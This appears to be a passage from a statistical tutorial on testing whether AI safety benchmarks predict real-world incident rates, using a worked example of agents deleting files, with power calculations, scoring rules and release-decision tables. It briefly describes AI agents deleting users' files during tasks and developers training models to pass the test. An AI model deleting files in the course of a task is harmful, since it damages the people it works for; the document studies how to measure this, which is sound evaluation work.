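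They could have counted serious incidents instead, using the list in the EU's Code, which includes deaths and serious cybersecurity breaches. But most releases would probably have no such incidents, so the test would have almost no statistical power.

The list of candidates has to include every variant. A second set of prompts for the same test counts as another candidate, and so does a different pass mark. Without the total count, nobody can work out how good the best candidate would look by luck.

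### The best of 20 useless indicators

For each candidate indicator, the testers correlate the change in the log test failure rate since the previous model with the change in the log deletion rate. They use changes because two rates that share a trend will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. They count only positive correlations as successes, because a model that fails more tests should also delete more files.

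Suppose that all 20 candidates are useless and unrelated to each other. The best one has an even chance of exceeding the correlation c for which

(chance that one useless indicator stays below c)^20 = 0.5

That chance must be 0.5^(1/20), or 96.6%, so a single useless indicator exceeds c 3.4% of the time. To find c, the testers use the standard conversion between a correlation r across n releases and a t-statistic:

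t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

With 12 releases, a useless indicator has a 3.4% chance of producing a t-statistic above 2.04, which corresponds to a correlation of 2.04 ÷ √(2.04² + 10), or 0.54. Among 20 independent useless indicators, there is about a 50% chance that at least one exceeds this value, so the best of them will typically correlate with the outcome at about 0.54.

The winning test in the example has a correlation of 0.65. A single useless test would do this well only 1.1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20 useless tests would is 1 − 0.989^20, or about 20%. The winner would need a correlation of about 0.75 to bring that chance down to 5%.

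Luck is a smaller problem than this calculation suggests, because real tests overlap. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, and noted that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. If the 20 tests amounted to only five separate measurements, the best useless test would typically reach a correlation of about 0.35. The testers can estimate how high a correlation luck would produce by shuffling the 12 outcomes among the releases thousands of times and recording the best correlation each time.

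### Freezing the forecast

A winner at 0.65 is worth testing further but not worth trusting yet. The testers write down a rule for turning its scores into forecasts:

forecast rate = previous model's rate × new test failure rate ÷ old test failure rate

If the previous model failed 8% of the test tasks and the new one fails 16%, they forecast twice as many deletions. They don't fit a slope to the 12 past releases because the 1/t rule from return forecasting suggests that estimating one would lower R² by about 8 percentage points (1/12). Their simpler rule will forecast poorly if deletions don't change in proportion to test failures.

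Testers should check the grader as well as freeze it, because small error rates matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose agents delete files in 10 of every 100,000 tasks, and the grader also wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless tasks. It will then report about 20 deletions per 100,000 tasks, half of them false. If a new model halves the true rate, the reported rate falls only from 20 to 15. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. When failures are rare, a random sample would contain hardly any, so testers should also have people review a large share of the flagged tasks. The UK AI Security Institute has published a statistical framework for assessing such graders, listed under *Science of Evaluations*.

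The testers then file the prompts, model settings, grader and rule with someone outside the group, as OpenAI did when it preregistered its GPT-5.4 forecasts. A second person should recompute the numbers. In the worked example by Yu and colleagues, multiplying the listed failure rate by the listed share of requests gives 0.15% for violence and extremism, but their table lists 1.15%. For sexual content it gives 0.90%, but the table lists 0.12%. Swapping the two shares would explain the printed results, and it changes which problem looks more common.

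### Baselines and the smallest useful improvement

The main baseline is the previous rate. The testers also forecast from the usage trend, in case deletions are rising only because people give agents harder work. They make a third forecast from a general capability score, in case the safety test adds no information beyond that score. In the example, the capability forecast did worse than the previous rate on the 12 past releases, so the testers drop it before the later releases begin.

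To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each of the 8 later releases replaces a model with the same known rate, 10 deletions per 100,000 tasks. The testers grade 5 million tasks per release, so the previous-rate baseline forecasts 500 deletions every time. They compare forecasts with the likelihood score that Williams and colleagues used, here in numbers of deletions:

score difference = forecast − baseline − observed × ln(forecast ÷ baseline)

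A negative difference favours the indicator. To make the total easier to interpret, they divide it by the difference that a perfect forecast would have achieved:

improvement = total score difference ÷ total for a perfect forecast

Like the out-of-sample R², this is negative when the baseline did better. A perfect forecast gets 100%.

The testers decide that an improvement below 20% wouldn't justify the cost of running the test. Without a threshold, people can argue that a tiny gain matters or that a large one doesn't.

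### Power with 5 or 500 events

The number of releases and the number of deletions in each both limit the test. Suppose the past releases show that the true deletion rate typically changes by about 25% from one model to the next, so the variance of the change in its logarithm is about 0.25², or 0.0625. Counting adds noise with a variance of about 1 divided by the number of events. Even a perfect forecast of the true changes would have a correlation with the measured ones of only

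√(0.0625 ÷ (0.0625 + 1 ÷ events))

This factor is 0.98 if the testers grade 5 million tasks per release, with 500 expected deletions, and 0.49 if they grade 50,000, with 5 expected deletions. If the winner's true correlation is 0.65, the testers can expect to measure a correlation of about 0.64 (0.65 × 0.98) with 5 million tasks and 0.32 (0.65 × 0.49) with 50,000.

| Expected deletions per release | Expected measured correlation | Power with 8 releases | Releases needed for 80% power |
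|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 18% | about 60 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 52% | about 14 |

The last two columns use a standard approximation based on A = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), where r is the measured correlation. For r = 0.64, A is 0.758. Power is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below √(8 − 3) × 0.758 − 1.645 = 0.05, and that chance is 52%. The number of releases needed is 3 + (2.49 ÷ 0.758)², or about 14.

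The testers can get more events by grading more tasks, but they have to wait for more releases. Even with 500 deletions each, 8 releases give only about an even chance of detecting a fairly strong relation. They should record this limit now so that they are less tempted to overinterpret a disappointing result later. The calculation also ignores noise in the test scores. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe statistical models that separate the sources of variation in benchmark results, which would help the testers decide whether to add test tasks or repeat the existing ones.

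### The eight later releases

The baseline forecast is 500 for every release in the table. The last column gives the score difference that a perfect forecast would have achieved.

| Release | Forecast | Observed | Score difference | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 650 | +49.5 | −20.5 |
| B | 800 | 700 | −29.0 | −35.5 |
| C | 700 | 480 | +38.5 | −0.4 |
| D | 600 | 620 | −13.0 | −13.4 |
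| E | 450 | 540 | +6.9 | −1.6 |
| F | 400 | 350 | −21.9 | −25.2 |
| G | 300 | 420 | +14.5 | −6.8 |
| H | 250 | 430 | +48.1 | −5.1 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | +93.5 | −108.5 |

For release A, the score difference is 1,000 − 500 − 650 × ln(1,000/500), or +49.5. A perfect forecast of 650 would have given 650 − 500 − 650 × ln(650/500), or −20.5.

The winner's improvement is 93.5 ÷ −108.5, or −86%, so it did much worse than repeating the previous rate. The trend baseline, which assumed a 5% rise each time, did slightly better than repeating the previous rate, with a total of 8 × 25 − 4,190 × ln(1.05), or −4.4.

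The winner's forecasts were too extreme. It forecast that deletions would double for release A and halve for release H, but they rose by 30% and fell by 14%. Halving every forecast change on the logarithmic scale, so that a forecast doubling becomes a rise of 41%, would have changed the total from +93.5 to −62.0, an improvement of 57%. The testers found this correction by looking at the outcomes, so they can't count it as a success on these eight releases. They can register the halved rule for the next group.

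With 5 expected deletions per release, the testers might have reached the opposite conclusion. The standard deviation that counting noise adds to the total score difference is about

√(sum of expected deletions × ln(forecast ÷ baseline)²)

If the observed figures in the table are the true averages, the counting noise in the total is 29.7. The total of 93.5 is more than three times that, so noise had less than one chance in a thousand of reversing the result. With one-hundredth of the data, the expected total would fall to 0.94 but the noise only to 2.97, and the indicator would appear to beat the baseline about 38% of the time.

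### Rate, direction or ranking

The same eight forecasts look much better under other scoring rules. The winner got the direction of change right for six releases and wrong for C and E. Someone guessing at random would have a 14% chance of getting at least six right ((28 + 8 + 1) ÷ 256).

It also ranked the releases well. The squared differences between forecast and observed ranks add up to 16, so the rank correlation is

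1 − 6 × 16 ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.81

A useless indicator would do this well only about 1% of the time. Rank correlation ignores the sizes of the forecast changes, and those sizes were the winner's main fault. With 5 deletions per release, counting noise would typically reduce this correlation to about 0.4, well below the 0.64 needed for significance with eight releases.

Which score to use depends on the decision. A company choosing between several agents needs a ranking, which can be right even if every forecast is double the true rate. A developer deciding whether to replace its current model needs the direction of change. When scoring direction, the testers might ignore very small forecast changes, so that a forecast rise of 1% doesn't count as much as a forecast doubling. Anyone estimating total damage, setting an insurance premium or comparing a model with a fixed limit needs an accurate rate.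 Williams and colleagues consider accurate rates the most ambitious goal, because anyone who forecasts them well will also get the directions right.

The testers have to choose the main score in step 5. If they calculate all three scores and report the best, they have in effect tried three indicators, so the ranking result deserves less confidence than the 1% figure implies.

### Stability and the record of actions

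An average can hide the fact that an indicator works for one developer and fails for another. Suppose releases A, C and H came from the same developer. Their score differences add up to +136.0, so the indicator did worse than the baseline on them overall. The differences for the other five releases add up to −42.5, so the indicator beat the baseline on those five taken together, though not on E or G.

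There are 56 ways to choose three releases from eight, so the chance that one particular developer's three releases would be the three worst is 1/56, or about 2%. But the testers also compare periods and types of use, and with half a dozen such comparisons, a coincidence like this is not very surprising. The pattern is a good reason to examine that developer's models, but not to exclude them from the result.

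Testers can compare types of use more easily when there are many events. If a release has 500 deletions, for example, they can divide them between supervised and unattended work and still have useful numbers in both groups, but 5 deletions would be too few.

In the example, the record of actions explains part of the problem. Release H originally failed the test about as often as its predecessor. Its developer then trained it on similar tasks, and its failure rate halved. A forecast based on the original score would have been 500, the same as the baseline, and the winner's total would have been +45.4 instead of +93.5. The testers should have specified in step 3 which score counts. If they didn't, they should report both totals.

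### From forecasts to a release decision

Suppose a developer can delay a release at a cost of $1 million, and the delay always fixes the problem. The testers count a release as bad if the deletion rate increases, and they count a forecast increase as a warning. The eight releases then divide as follows.

| | Bad release | Acceptable release |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 3 (A, B, D) | 1 (C) |
| No warning | 1 (E) | 3 (F, G, H) |

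The developer could never delay, delay only after a warning, or always delay. Delaying only after a warning leads to four delays at $1 million each and one miss. If a miss costs $3 million, the total is $7 million. The next table compares the three policies in millions of dollars.

| Cost of a miss | Never delay | Follow warnings | Always delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
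| 10 | 40 | 14 | 8 |

After a warning, three in four releases were bad, so a delay is worthwhile if a miss costs more than $1 million ÷ 0.75, or $1.33 million. Without a warning, one in four was bad, so a delay is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than $1 million ÷ 0.25, or $4 million. The indicator is useful only when a miss costs between $1.33 million and $4 million, because the developer should never delay below that range and always delay above it, whether or not there is a warning.

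These limits are very uncertain. One bad release in four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. With only 5 expected deletions per release, the testers couldn't be sure which releases were bad. A model like release A would average 6.5 deletions in the smaller sample, but it would have a 37% chance of showing 5 or fewer, which would make it look no worse than its predecessor.

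When a miss costs $10 million, the developer can stop delaying releases that get no warning only if fewer than 10% of them are bad. By the 3/N rule, the developer would need about 30 such releases, none of them bad, to show this.

### Repeating the test after adoption

If the testers publish the indicator and developers start using it to decide on releases, the developers will have a reason to train their models to pass it, as the developer of release H did. The indicator's earlier record may then no longer apply, so the testers should keep scoring its forecasts and compare the results from before and after adoption.

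They should also keep some test tasks secret. If models improve on the published tasks but not on the secret ones, developers are probably training to the test. NIST launched a programme in 2026 that evaluates models on test data they can't have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Testers could reasonably re-check an indicator whenever the EU's Code requires companies that sign it to update their safety report on a model. They must do this if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of the model's evaluations, if the model's use changes substantially, or after serious incidents or near misses. For their most capable models, companies must normally update the report at least every six months.

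### "Not shown to predict" and "shown not to predict"

The winner lost to the previous rate on these eight releases by an average of 11.7 points each. The score differences have a standard deviation of 31.4, so the 95% interval for the long-run average is

11.7 ± 2.36 × 31.4 ÷ √8

or from about −15 to +38. The smallest useful improvement, 20% of 108.5 spread over eight releases, is a score difference of −2.7. The interval includes that value and much better ones, so the indicator might still forecast rates usefully in the long run. The testers can say that it has not been shown to predict deletion rates better than the previous rate does. They can't say that it has been shown not to.

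The stronger statement would require the whole interval to lie above −2.7, which would take about 21 releases if the average and standard deviation stayed the same. If the whole interval lay below −2.7, the testers could say that the indicator makes a useful improvement. An interval entirely below zero that included −2.7 would show only that the indicator beats the baseline, perhaps by too little to matter.

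If the testers had chosen ranking as the main score, they could report that the indicator ranked these releases better than chance. But the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.96, so they couldn't say whether it ranks models well or only slightly better than guessing.

With 5 expected deletions per release, they would have too little evidence for any of these conclusions, and a very good indicator and a useless one would both show no significant difference from the baseline. They should publish the interval and the power calculation with the result, so that nobody mistakes the result of too small a test for evidence that the indicator doesn't work.
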